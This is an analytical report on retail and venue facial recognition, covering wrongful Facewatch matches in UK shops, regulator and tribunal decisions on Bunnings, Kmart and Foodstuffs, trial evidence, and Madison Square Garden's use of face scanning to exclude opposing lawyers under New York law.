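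Because retrospective search does not send a guard after somebody who has just walked in, a false match is less likely to lead to a public accusation on the spot, and the investigator has time to check it. But the software still has to make templates of everyone in the footage it searches, and an unnoticed false match could add somebody else's thefts to a person's record.

Carlo objected to "daily digital ID checks just to go to the supermarket". That description fits Facewatch's cameras better than searches run after a crime, though much depends on how often Tesco runs those searches and how much footage it keeps.

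### Sara, Danielle Horan and Warren Rajah

Facewatch and its customers often attribute mistakes to "human error". The term covers different failures, and the victims have had to prove different things.

In 2024 staff at a Home Bargains shop accused a teenager known as Sara of shoplifting, searched her bag, told her to leave and banned her from every shop that used Facewatch. She told them she had never stolen anything. Facewatch admitted only later, in correspondence, that it had mistaken her for somebody else, according to Big Brother Watch's *Private Sector Use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The software had made a false match, and Facewatch's "super-recogniser", a person with an unusual talent for recognising faces, had failed to catch it. Sara began a legal challenge with Big Brother Watch's support.

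Staff escorted Danielle Horan out of two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester in 2025 because a shop had wrongly reported her as a thief, according to Asian Trader's *Woman faces humiliation as falsely marked as shoplifter*. The software recognised her correctly, so more accurate software would not have helped her. Facewatch blamed human error in the shop. Its own review of the report should have been a safeguard, but a reviewer who relies on the shop's account may not notice that the account is wrong.

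Horan really was the woman in the picture, so proving her identity could not clear her name. Someone had to establish that the alleged theft had not happened. Big Brother Watch says people on the watchlist often do not know what a shop has accused them of, and have to send Facewatch or a similar company their name, date of birth and identity documents to find out.

In February 2026, three employees at Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, told Warren Rajah to leave and took away his shopping. They had confused Rajah, who was not on the watchlist, with someone who was, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury's slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*. They directed him to Facewatch, which asked for a picture of him and one of his passport, Asian Trader reports. Facewatch then told him that it had "no incidents or alerts" about him and had played no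 part in the matter.

Rajah therefore had to go back to Sainsbury's, which apologised and gave him a £75 voucher. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* quotes a spokesperson saying this was "not an issue with the facial recognition technology". That is a fair description of the software, but a shop that buys the system also relies on its employees to find the right person after an alert, so any measure of how well the system works should include their mistakes. Rajah had to send Facewatch a photo of his face and a copy of his passport to prove that he was not in its database. Facewatch says it deletes proof of identity once it has verified the person.

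The public cannot always tell why a shop wrongly removed someone. In August 2026 staff at Sainsbury's in Dulwich refused to serve Matt Arnold as he waited at a self-service checkout, because of an alleged incident earlier that week. They sent him to Facewatch, which confirmed the next day that the shop had wrongly removed him. Retail Gazette reports that Facewatch blamed human error, which could mean a bad watchlist entry or a confused employee. Sainsbury's apologised, gave Arnold a £150 voucher and paused the cameras in Dulwich. *Sainsbury’s sticks with facial recognition despite “false shoplifter” controversy* (Neerman, 2026) reports that the company still went ahead with the wider expansion.

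TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman who was told to leave a Budgens shop and accused of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months. The system might have wrongly matched her face to the thief's, the shop might have reported the wrong face, or an employee might have approached the wrong customer. She could not tell which had happened, so she did not know whether to complain to Facewatch or the shop.

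Big Brother Watch has heard from dozens of people who say shops wrongly stopped them. These reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because many people with the same experience may never have contacted the group. They also do not support Facewatch's figure of 99.98%, which would need a published definition and independent testing.

### What the Information Commissioner decided

The ICO finished an investigation of Facewatch in March 2023, and both the company and its critics claim the result as a success. In its closing letter, the ICO (2023) agreed that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose for which the law allows companies to use biometric data. But it found that Facewatch had failed to balance this purpose against people's rights. The company had breached rules on fairness and transparency, on how long and for what purposes it kept data, on biometric data and data about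 alleged crimes, and on the rights of children.

In July 2022, Big Brother Watch filed a legal complaint about Facewatch's cameras in Southern Co-op shops. The group considers that these findings vindicated its complaint, but the complaint cannot have prompted them, because the ICO had already told Facewatch about the breaches in February 2022.

The ICO imposed no penalty because Facewatch had made or promised improvements. When the ICO released the letter, it blacked out the list of improvements, partly so that companies would still trust it to treat their replies discreetly. According to other statements, the changes included concentrating on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, putting up more signs and sending fewer alerts.

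The headline in the trade publication Police Professional, *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO*, goes further than the ICO did. In the article, the ICO's Stephen Bonner warns that the outcome is not a "green light" for using face recognition everywhere.

In the letter, the ICO also promised to look at Facewatch again if it heard of further incidents. The cases of Sara, Horan and Rajah all came later, but the ICO has since responded publicly mainly with guidance, and no penalty against Facewatch is publicly known.

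Big Brother Watch argues that Facewatch is breaching the limit on whom it may list. It cites a 64-year-old woman whom Home Bargains wrongly accused of stealing less than £1 worth of paracetamol. Even if she had stolen it, the offence would hardly have been significant. Facewatch's privacy notice requires reasonable suspicion of an unlawful act but does not mention repetition or seriousness, so it does not resolve the dispute.

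The group also objects in principle to shops accusing people of crimes without a police investigation and then banning them from other companies' premises. It notes that Facewatch's earlier rules let shops list people for antisocial behaviour, including begging and street drinking. Facewatch replies that it shares images "only of witnessed and evidenced offenders".

The ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) cites an industry estimate of almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 violent incidents against shop staff a year. Retailers disagree about whether face recognition is the answer. Paul Gerrard of the Co-op Group told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that his company had no plans to use it, because he could not see what helpful action an alert would lead to. Even if the alert is correct, an employee who confronts a suspected thief may get hurt.

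The ICO's July 2026 guidance for small shops, *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, allows face recognition but sets a "high bar" because the cameras scan everyone. It requires a shop to consider alternatives, assess the risk of identifying the wrong person and decide case by case whether somebody belongs on a watchlist. The ICO's separate guidance, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, requires human review to be active and have a real influence on the outcome, so an employee who accepts every alert would not meet that standard.

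One of the ICO's examples suggests how limited it thinks sharing should be. A shopkeeper whose customer has attacked a cashier puts up a notice with one picture where only staff can see it, tells them not to share it outside the business, and sets a date, perhaps three months later, to review the notice. The example does not involve face recognition or set a limit for Facewatch. Facewatch would keep a violent person's entry for two years and alert other companies' shops. The ICO's guidance can also permit such sharing if it is necessary and has proper safeguards.

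It is difficult to tell how many shops meet these standards. In February 2026 someone asked the ICO whether it was tracking the use of face recognition cameras, and it replied that it held no such information (*IC-471489-C4N9*, 2026).

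## Bunnings and Foodstuffs: when security justifies scanning every customer

The ICO's letter about Facewatch did not make clear exactly what had satisfied the regulator. Two later decisions, in Australia and New Zealand, contain much more detail. In each, an official body decided that a retailer was justified in scanning every customer to find a small number of repeat offenders. The New Zealand retailer also ran a trial with comparison shops, which provides some of the best public evidence on whether the technology reduces crime.

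### Four milliseconds at Bunnings

The Australian hardware chain Bunnings used face recognition in 62 shops in New South Wales and Victoria between November 2018 and November 2021, according to the law firm Gadens. Its watchlist listed people whom Bunnings knew or reasonably suspected to have committed violence, threats, organised retail crime, refund fraud or serious theft in its shops. When the software reported a match, an employee checked it before alerting guards and managers.

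Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, reports that if a face matched nobody, the system deleted the picture and the template after an average of 4.17 milliseconds. Facewatch, by comparison, keeps pictures of unmatched faces for up to seven days.

Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled in late 2024 that Bunnings had breached the privacy of probably hundreds of thousands of people. Vladimirova's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the failings Kind found: customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, staff lacked training, Bunnings had no clear policy on handling the data, and the system went further than was reasonably required to deal with crime and threats. Clayton Utz's *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* reports that Kind accepted the system could reduce violence and theft, but considered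 it the most intrusive option and disproportionate, because it affected everyone who entered.

Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider official decisions. On 4 February 2026, the tribunal overturned Kind's finding on consent but upheld those on notice, governance and the privacy policy ([2026] ARTA 130).

### How the tribunal reasoned

Australia's Privacy Act generally bars companies from collecting sensitive information, including biometric templates, without consent. The tribunal therefore had to decide whether Bunnings had collected anything from customers whose faces produced no match.

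Bunnings conceded that the Act sets no minimum time for a collection, but still disputed that it had collected these customers' data. According to Gadens, the tribunal found that Bunnings had collected data at three steps. Capturing a face for the software was a collection because the security cameras and the software did not operate independently. Creating the template was also a collection, as was holding the picture and template in the server's working memory to complete the comparison, even for four milliseconds.

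Bunnings also argued that a picture of a face is not biometric information until software has processed it further. The tribunal followed an earlier decision about Clearview AI, a company that built a face database from web photographs, and held that a picture taken for biometric identification is already biometric information. A retailer therefore cannot avoid the Act by deleting faces quickly.

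Bunnings then had to show that it did not need consent, which it could not realistically have obtained from every customer. It relied on two exemptions. One applies when a company reasonably believes collecting the information is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and asking for consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The other applies when a company has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct related to its business, and reasonably believes it needs the information to take appropriate action.

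Much depended on the words "reasonably believes". According to Gilbert + Tobin, Kind had asked whether the scanning was necessary, while the tribunal asked whether the facts at the time would have led a reasonable person to believe that it was. The tribunal's test is easier for a retailer to pass, since a reasonable belief can still be wrong. But a sincere belief is not enough. The tribunal examined whether the system suited the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

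The fullest official summary of the tribunal's answers is in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide by Kind's office, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Bunnings had records of organised theft and of serious abuse by repeat offenders. Staff in a Bunnings shop faced threatening or abusive behaviour at least every two to three days. The watchlist could identify only a small proportion of all offenders, but it let staff remove some of them before they did anything, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting them afterwards. The tribunal thought the human check adequately reduced the risk of acting on a false alert.

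When it considered alternatives to face recognition, the tribunal stressed how unusual the shops were. They are large, have several entrances, let customers drive vehicles inside, and sell axes and drills that an attacker can pick up. The tribunal found that no other security measure could identify repeat offenders the way face recognition did.

This is the most debatable part of the reasoning because it depends on how one defines the problem. Hardly anything except face recognition can identify repeat offenders at the door across a large chain. But if the aim is to reduce injuries and abuse, more guards or a different layout might achieve much of that without scanning anyone's face. The OAIC guide tries to limit the effect of this argument by advising retailers that an alternative counts if it is a practical and effective way to achieve the same outcome, even if it is less effective than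 face recognition.

In considering proportionality, the tribunal counted the four-millisecond deletion time in Bunnings' favour, because it left hackers little chance of stealing the data and Bunnings little chance of selling it. The tribunal also found that nobody could reconstruct a face from this system's templates, which is not true of every product. It concluded that the intrusion was significant but not disproportionate to the safety of staff and customers, and that both exemptions applied.

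### Why Bunnings still broke the law

The exemptions removed the need for consent, but Bunnings still had to tell people what it was doing. One of its entrance signs mentioned only "video surveillance", and another said "Video surveillance, which may include facial recognition, is utilised", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Facial recognition and privacy*. Customers could not tell from the second sign whether the shop was scanning their faces, or why. The tribunal found the notices inadequate. Even a small risk of a false alert was a further reason to give proper notice.

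Bunnings' privacy policy mentioned cameras but not face recognition. The company argued that disclosing the system would have warned offenders about it, and the tribunal replied that a warning could deter them. Secrecy is hard to defend, at Bunnings or at Rite Aid, if the aim is to prevent violence rather than catch people.

Bunnings had taken legal advice, trained staff and restricted access to the system, but it had never written a formal assessment of the privacy risks. The tribunal called for one that was "formal, structured and documented". Gilbert + Tobin point out that such an assessment would probably also have exposed the problems with the signs and the privacy policy.

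### The Commissioner's response and an academic objection

Kind said in an OAIC statement that she had not appealed, and described the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". In July 2026 her office revised its guidance to match. A chain can assess similar shops together, but it should separately assess any with different threats or layouts. Scanning everyone would be disproportionate for less serious offences that involve neither violence nor repeat offending.

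The guidance also warns that a system might be disproportionate if it deals with only a narrow part of the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the Bunnings result, since Bunnings' list could identify only a small share of offenders. The severity of the incidents its system prevented may explain the difference. A retailer with many petty thefts and few assaults would have a weaker case, even if its software identified a larger share of the thieves.

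Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, objects to the whole approach. She argues that a face cannot be changed like a password, yet the decision makes its collection depend on what the company needs and believes, and gives no weight to whether the person scanned agrees. She expects workplaces and schools to use the same safety argument, supported by little more than "a risk-management narrative based on personal statements".

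That description understates the evidence, because Bunnings had records of incidents and the tribunal tested the company's belief against them. But her main concern is still valid, because the company holds nearly all the evidence about crime in its shops and individual customers can do little to challenge it. The unlawful-activity exemption does not even require the company to show that asking for consent would be impracticable.

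Australians have also become more worried about face recognition. In a survey cited by the OAIC, 45% named it as one of their biggest privacy risks in 2026, up from 27% in 2023.

### Kmart and refund fraud

Kmart Australia used face recognition mainly to detect people who returned goods they had not bought. The system ran in one shop from June 2020 and eventually in 28. Kmart switched it off in July 2022 in response to an investigation by the Privacy Commissioner's office (Kind, 2025, *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*).

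The software photographed each customer five or six times at the entrance and made a template from the best picture. It did the same for anyone who came to the returns counter, and compared the new template with two galleries. One was a watchlist of suspected refund fraudsters, which the 28 shops shared. The other covered everyone who had recently entered that shop.

If a customer asked for a refund without a receipt, the employee could use a match in the second gallery to find the video of that customer walking in, presumably to check whether they were already carrying the item. Kmart trained staff to do this only in suspicious circumstances, such as a missing receipt or a watchlist match. Kind also observed that the video gave staff grounds for suspicion but did not "detect" fraud, the word Kmart had used.

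Kmart therefore had to keep a searchable template of every visitor, including people who never went to the returns counter. The retention period is blacked out in the published decision, but it was long enough to compare a person at the counter with earlier arrivals. Bunnings needed each template only long enough to make one comparison.

Kmart relied on the exemption for unlawful activity, and Kind found in August 2025 that it did not apply. Kmart had also failed to give proper notice or describe the system in its privacy policy. She ordered Kmart not to repeat the practice, to publish an apology and an explanation, and to destroy the data after keeping it for a year.

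Kind decided the Kmart case before the tribunal ruled on Bunnings. Kmart has asked the tribunal to review the decision, and the OAIC says the hearings are due in early 2027. The tribunal's emphasis on reasonable belief could help Kmart, and some of the fraudsters did threaten or attack staff. But the central purpose of Kmart's system was to protect money, and it stored far more data about innocent customers than Bunnings' system did. Both facts weaken Kmart's case compared with Bunnings'.

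### A trial in 25 supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, which franchises more than 300 supermarkets and other food shops in New Zealand, was using face recognition before anyone measured its effect. The consumer group Consumer NZ found it in 29 of the company's shops in 2022, according to its *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*. The deputy privacy commissioner said at the time that Foodstuffs did not seem to have recorded whether the system kept people safe. The Privacy Commissioner then recommended a trial, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*.

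The Foodstuffs trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Each shop had its own watchlist of people who had behaved violently, threatened someone or committed other serious offences there, and could not share it with other shops. Two trained employees had to confirm each match before anybody acted on it. Scarlatti, an analytics firm hired by Foodstuffs, evaluated the results.

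RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Scarlatti compared changes in harmful behaviour in the trial shops with changes in shops without the system. The main outcome was the number of serious incidents, including assaults, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct. Crime was rising across the chain, so without comparison shops, a before-and-after comparison might have shown more incidents in the trial shops even if the cameras were helping.

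Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) gives Scarlatti's estimate of a 16% reduction, or around 100 incidents avoided. In later documents, the company put the number at about 115. Scarlatti attributed roughly half of the reduction to employees approaching repeat offenders before they caused trouble, and the rest to offenders staying away. Sales in the trial shops did not change detectably compared with other Foodstuffs shops, so the cameras seem to have driven few customers away.

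The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) gives the scale of the scanning:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 225,972,004 |
| Deleted within a minute | 99.999% |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |

The first number counts repeated scans of the same person. It comes to more than 42,000 scans per shop per day, so the cameras must have scanned many customers several times on one visit. Dividing the alerts by the scans therefore does not give a false-match rate per customer. Alerts were rare, with an average shop getting about one every three days.

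### How strong the evidence is

The Foodstuffs trial is much more informative than Sainsbury's reported 46% fall in theft and abuse, which came without results from comparison shops. The trial's estimate is also much smaller. But its design had serious weaknesses. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Mary Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, describes them, drawing on the Privacy Commissioner's full inquiry report.

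Shops were not randomly assigned to use face recognition, so the trial shops may have differed from the others in ways that affected crime. If they had joined after an unusually bad period, for example, incidents might have fallen anyway. The comparison shops also lost interest and stopped reporting regularly. According to Sagen, the study then relied more on how outcomes changed over time, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the cameras from other changes.

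Offenders who move to other shops can also make the trial look more successful than it was. If a man avoids a trial shop and abuses staff at a comparison shop instead, the gap in incidents between the two shops widens, although nobody is safer overall.

Consumer NZ doubted the numbers even before the final report. Foodstuffs first claimed that the trial had avoided 130 incidents of assault and abuse, but it had recorded only 130 such incidents across all 320 of its shops in an earlier six-month period. The final estimate is also hard to reconcile with those statistics. If 100 to 115 avoided incidents represent a 16% reduction, Scarlatti must have expected roughly 625 to 720 incidents in the 25 trial shops had they not used the cameras. The trial probably counted a wider range of behaviour, or recorded it more thoroughly, than the routine statistics did. Foodstuffs refused to give Consumer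 NZ the data, so outsiders could not check.

Later results are positive but weaker. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the evaluator's estimates from the start of the trial to the beginning of July 2026. Serious harmful behaviour was an estimated 13% lower than expected without the system, shoplifting 23% lower, and breaches of bans from the shops 31% lower. The evaluator credited the system with preventing 369 serious incidents. Subtracting the 115 from the trial leaves about 254 over the next 22 months, or 12 a month compared with 16 a month during the trial. If the number of shops stayed about the same, the effect may have faded, or the first estimate may have been slightly too high.

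The evidence therefore supports a modest reduction in incidents at the shops that use the system, though the size is uncertain. It does not show that crime fell across the neighbourhood. The trial also did not compare face recognition with spending the same money on guards, which is the comparison most useful to a retailer looking for a less intrusive alternative.

### Wrong people and missing notes

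Scarlatti found that staff had approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave. Staff had approached somebody in about half of the 1,742 cases, so about one in every 100 approaches was to the wrong person. Foodstuffs claimed to be right "over 98% of the time". That is plausible for the approaches but not for the alerts, since staff confirmed only about 69% of those. Some of the others may also have been correct, but staff may have been unable to check them in time or may not have recorded what they found.

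According to Sagen, the inquiry report estimated that the checking process failed up to 13 times. She adds 104 cases in which the employees' notes did not make clear whether the match was right, whether they had approached the person, or both, for a total of 117 "potential" failures. She then treats these as actual failures. The records do not support that, but Foodstuffs cannot show that they were all correct either. The true number of people wrongly approached could be well above nine.

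One of them was a Māori woman whom a Rotorua supermarket banned even though she had shown identification. Sagen reports that poor watchlist pictures contributed to a serious misidentification during the trial, and that Foodstuffs had not checked for them beforehand. Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% because of two mistakes, according to Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*. The company has since raised it to 93%. These figures are similarity scores, although the Commissioner's announcement describes them as the likelihood of a match.

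Scarlatti blamed all nine mistakes on people rather than software. This slightly understates the software's role, because an employee can only wrongly confirm a match that the software has reported. Sagen quotes the evaluator's judgment that face recognition most likely raises the chance that staff will wrongly approach someone, because they approach more people. According to the official figures, the trial avoided about 9 to 13 serious incidents for each person wrongly approached.

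The trial could not show whether Māori and Pacific customers were misidentified more often, because Foodstuffs, citing privacy, did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. Even with that data, nine misidentifications would have been too few for a reliable comparison.

### What New Zealand's Commissioner decided

Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster found in June 2025 that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. New Zealand does not generally require consent for this kind of collection, so his decision depended on whether the system was necessary and how well Foodstuffs had limited the intrusion. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists the safeguards that reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. Foodstuffs required quick deletion, separate watchlists and checks by two people. It also barred shops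 from listing children or people they thought vulnerable, and banned the use of the pictures to train software.

Webster warned that the software came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population. He therefore insisted on human checks, and told Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy and how staff responded. He was also concerned because people need supermarkets. Simpson Grierson notes that 95% of New Zealanders shop at one of the two big grocery groups each week. A wrongful ban from one of them can be much harder to live with than a ban from a hardware shop.

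Public opinion was less clear than Foodstuffs suggested. The company cited a survey in which 79% of people accepted face recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. But Sagen reports that in Foodstuffs' own in-shop survey, most people preferred more security staff in principle, and only 67% knew their shop was using the technology.

Webster stressed that his finding applied only to this trial. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, nevertheless cited the trial as evidence in the proportionality assessment for its own system, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

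### The Biometric Processing Privacy Code

Webster's office was already writing stricter rules for all automated uses of biometric data. The Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 took effect on 3 November 2025 and gave organisations already using such systems until 3 August 2026 to comply.

Under the Code, an organisation must show that its system is effective for a lawful purpose and that no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. It must also adopt reasonable safeguards and have good grounds to believe that the system is proportionate. This means weighing the benefits against the privacy risk and considering the cultural effects on Māori. A benefit to the public, or a clear benefit to the people scanned, must outweigh the risk, while a benefit only to the organisation must outweigh it substantially.

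With limited exceptions, the Code also restricts using biometric systems to infer people's health, mood, emotions or personality, or to sort them by characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects, such as ethnicity and sex. These limits apply even if the software doesn't identify anyone by name.

In its August 2026 assessment, Foodstuffs concluded that its system was necessary and proportionate. It counted safer shops as a public benefit and lower losses from theft as a private one. Much as Bunnings had, it argued that alternatives such as extra security, training and better layouts did not allow staff to identify previous offenders before they caused more harm. Foodstuffs was assessing its own system, but the Privacy Commissioner can investigate whether its conclusion was right.

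### The same cameras for marketing

If Bunnings had used its cameras to recognise good customers, it could not have relied on either exemption, because regular shoppers are neither a serious threat nor suspected of wrongdoing. It would have needed their consent, and according to the OAIC guide, a sign at the door is generally not enough. Customers must be properly informed, choose freely, agree to a specific and current use, and have the capacity to understand it.

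A retailer could get valid consent to face recognition from loyalty scheme members by asking them when they join. But a camera at the entrance would still have to make a face template of everyone else to find out who was a member, and under the Bunnings ruling that counts as collection even if the template exists for only a few milliseconds. The retailer would probably need a separate camera that members could choose to use.

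Kmart's system was technically closer to marketing, because a gallery of everyone who has entered a shop can recognise returning customers as well as refund fraudsters. If Kmart wins its review, it will be because it suspected crime, and that would not entitle it to use the gallery to study shopping habits.

In New Zealand, the finding in favour of Foodstuffs would not cover marketing either. The trial rules allowed the system to be used only to reduce serious harm by repeat offenders, and it deleted other customers' data within a minute, so it could not have built a history of their visits. A shop that wanted such a history would have to keep the templates for much longer, giving up one of the main safeguards Webster relied on.

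Without a general consent rule, marketing would be easier to defend there than in Australia, but the Code's proportionality test would still be a serious obstacle. Higher sales mainly benefit the shop, so they would have to substantially outweigh the privacy risk. A discount might count as a benefit to customers, though a shop can offer one with an ordinary loyalty card. The Code's limits on sorting people would also restrict an advertising screen that guessed a shopper's sex or mood, even if it deleted every face immediately.

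## Madison Square Garden and Wegmans: security cameras and other business purposes in New York

Once a company has face recognition at its doors, it can use the system for purposes unrelated to crime. The owner of Madison Square Garden, a New York sports arena, used its system to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing the company. The supermarket chain Wegmans promises to use its cameras only for security. New York City has had a law on such systems since 2021, but it does not require a company to keep to its original purpose.

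### Lawyers on the watchlist

Madison Square Garden has used face recognition at its entrances since 2018, according to *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* (Cox, 2026). Its owner, MSG Entertainment, also runs Radio City Music Hall and the Beacon Theatre. In June 2022 the company barred all lawyers at any firm in litigation against it until the case was over. *Exclusionary Tech at Sports and Entertainment Venues* (Malone, 2025) reports that the software identified the lawyers from the profile pictures on their firms' websites.

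Law firm portraits are well suited to a watchlist because they usually show a well-lit face looking at the camera, with the person's name and employer beside it. The company could add these lawyers without having filmed them before, even if they had done nothing at its venues. Anyone whose employer puts staff photographs online could end up on a similar list.

If a visitor's face matched, security staff removed them. *Madison Square Garden Owner Facing Class Action*, a page on the legal news site ClassAction.org, describes several removals cited in a lawsuit against the company. In November 2022, security removed a mother who was with her daughter's Girl Scout group at a Radio City show because her firm was suing the company, though she had no part in the case. Two months later, security ejected a 61-year-old lawyer from the Garden for the same reason.

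The company argued that face recognition makes its venues safer and that a private owner can set the terms of entry (Nassar-Smith, 2024). Its chief executive, James Dolan, publicly defended the ban (Fortune, *Madison Square Garden owner James Dolan stands by his decision*, 2023). In August 2026 a spokesperson said that people have always recognised each other's faces and that this now happens electronically (Lane, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, 2026).

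The comparison with human recognition leaves out scale, because no doorman could memorise the faces of hundreds of lawyers he has never met and pick them out of an arena crowd. Without the software, the company could still have cancelled season tickets, but it could hardly have found a Girl Scout's mother in the queue. Safety does not explain her removal either, since nobody has suggested that she was dangerous.

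### What a change of purpose is

The Garden first installed the system to detect dangerous people and added pictures of the lawyers to its reference gallery in June 2022, according to Biometric Update's *NYC venue company MSGE loses bid to dismiss biometric privacy suit*. The system's new purpose required changing only the gallery and the reason for an alert, not the cameras or software.

A visitor cannot see such a change, because the company was already scanning everyone. The change also takes little effort, since adding a person requires only one photograph. Better accuracy would not protect visitors. The software correctly recognised the mother at Radio City, and a more accurate system would have let the company enforce its ban more thoroughly.

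People who aren't lawyers are affected too, because every addition to a watchlist raises the chance of a false match. Suppose the company adds 500 lawyers and 20,000 people come to a game. With one false match per million comparisons, the new entries would cause about 10 false alerts.

Quick deletion of unmatched faces, a useful safeguard against marketing, would not have helped the lawyers, because their templates were on the watchlist.

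### Tickets and liquor licences

The lawyers' best legal protection was Section 40-b of New York's Civil Rights Law, an older law unrelated to biometrics. It bars certain places of entertainment from wrongfully refusing people with valid tickets. Larry Hutcher, a lawyer who had represented ticket resellers against the company, sued after it cancelled his Knicks season tickets and banned his whole firm.

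In March 2023 a state appeal court agreed with the trial judge that the company had to admit ticket holders to concerts and plays but could bar the lawyers from sporting events, according to the ABA Journal. But Malone describes the ruling as upholding the ban at concerts too. A June 2023 decision fits the ABA Journal's account better. The trial judge, Lyle Frank, ruled for Myron Rabij, a lawyer at the same firm who had a valid ticket to an event at the company's Hulu Theatre. According to Brooklyn Eagle's *Caught in the act* (2023), one of the company's own lawyers allegedly escorted Rabij out after the software identified him.

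So the company could use the same camera to exclude a lawyer from a basketball game but not from a concert. NYSBA (2023), a report by the state's bar association, recommended broadening section 40-b. State legislators had already proposed adding sporting events, but Malone reports that the bill was still in committee in spring 2025. A broader section 40-b would stop the company from turning lawyers away, but the company could still scan their faces.

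Politicians also pressured the company. A New York State Senate page describes a letter asking it to adopt a written policy for destroying biometric data, and notes that the Garden receives a state tax abatement worth about $43 million a year. The class action complaint says that after legislators demanded an end to the practice, the company withdrew one lawmaker's invitation to drop the puck at a Rangers game.

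The state's liquor regulator had more direct power, and charged the company with breaking a rule that requires licensed venues to be open to the public. Dolan sued the regulator and lost, so it could still pursue the charges. *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork* (Kost, 2026) reports that the regulator dropped them in a settlement in July 2026. The three venues paid $10,000 each over an unauthorised corporate change. The regulator said that the settlement did not endorse the exclusions or the use of face recognition, and that it was reviewing its access rules. The dispute had lasted several years, but the regulator had not established whether a licensed venue may turn away its owner's legal opponents.

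### New York City's law of 2021

The city's law on biometric data took effect on 9 July 2021. Under the New York City Administrative Code (2021), any commercial establishment that collects, retains, converts, stores or shares customers' biometric identifier information must put a "clear and conspicuous sign" near all its customer entrances. The sign must disclose this in plain language, in a form the city prescribes. The business does not have to state why it scans people, so the Garden could add lawyers to its watchlist without changing its signs.

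The second rule makes it unlawful to sell, lease or trade biometric identifier information, to share it for something of value, or to "otherwise profit from the transaction" of it. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman points out that this rule applies to any person or organisation and covers more than customers' data. It would therefore apply to a software vendor that sold shoppers' face templates, even if the vendor never ran a shop.

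People harmed by a violation can sue. For a missing or inadequate sign, they must first give the business written notice and wait 30 days, according to the New York City Administrative Code. If the business fixes the problem by then, it can avoid the lawsuit. This makes the sign rule weak, because a shop can leave its sign down until somebody complains. The notice requirement does not apply to the ban on selling or profiting.

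Damages are $500 for violating the sign requirement or negligently breaching the sales ban, and $5,000 for breaching the ban intentionally or recklessly. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) notes that a customer who wins can also recover legal fees.

Neither rule requires consent, as Illinois law does, or limits how long a business can keep the data. A business complies with both rules if it puts up the sign and doesn't trade in the data.

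### Did the Garden profit from faces?

In March 2023, ticket buyers brought a federal class action that tested the second rule. They argued that the company collected face data from everyone who entered and shared it with at least one outside vendor, whose software the company used to exclude lawyers. They said the threat of exclusion discouraged lawyers from suing, and that the resulting savings in legal costs were a profit from the transaction of biometric information.

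The company replied that the plaintiffs had not alleged a sale. In January 2024 Magistrate Judge James Cott recommended letting the claim proceed, because the alleged facts, if true, could show that the company had shared the data to profit from lower litigation expenses, according to MediaPost's *Madison Square Garden Defeats Suit Over Facial Recognition*. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected the recommendation and dismissed the case in May.

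Kaplan accepted, for the purposes of the decision, that sharing face data had helped the company enforce its ban, but not that the savings were a profit from the sharing. They came from a "broader program" of excluding lawyers, in which the face data was only a tool. The company was the vendor's customer, and Kaplan thought it defied common sense to say that a company profits by buying a service.

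He also relied on the rest of the law. The sign rule allows businesses to collect and share biometric data for commercial purposes if they warn the public. Businesses do this because they expect some benefit, so if every benefit counted as a profit, the second rule would forbid much of what the sign rule allows. A supermarket that used an outside vendor to reduce theft would then be breaking the law even if it posted the required sign.

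This last argument is persuasive and fits the law's history. Constangy's *Fan challenges use of facial recognition at New York Mets' Citi Field* reports that the City Council had heard warnings that companies could sell face data for marketing without people's consent. It also describes a later lawsuit against Citi Field, which likewise answered that it had not sold any data.

Kaplan's reading leaves companies a lot of freedom. A venue could make money by using its own face data to work out which customers spend the most, without selling or trading the data. It would be different if a vendor gave the venue a discount in exchange for faces to train its software on, because the venue would be sharing the data for something of value. Kaplan said the Garden's use of biometric data might be objectionable, but on the facts alleged it did not break this law.

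### The files that hackers published

In June 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters published 45 gigabytes of Madison Square Garden's data after a ransom deadline passed. *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the data included surveillance logs from up to 26 million visitors. If that is right, the risk extended to far more people than the few the company wanted to exclude.

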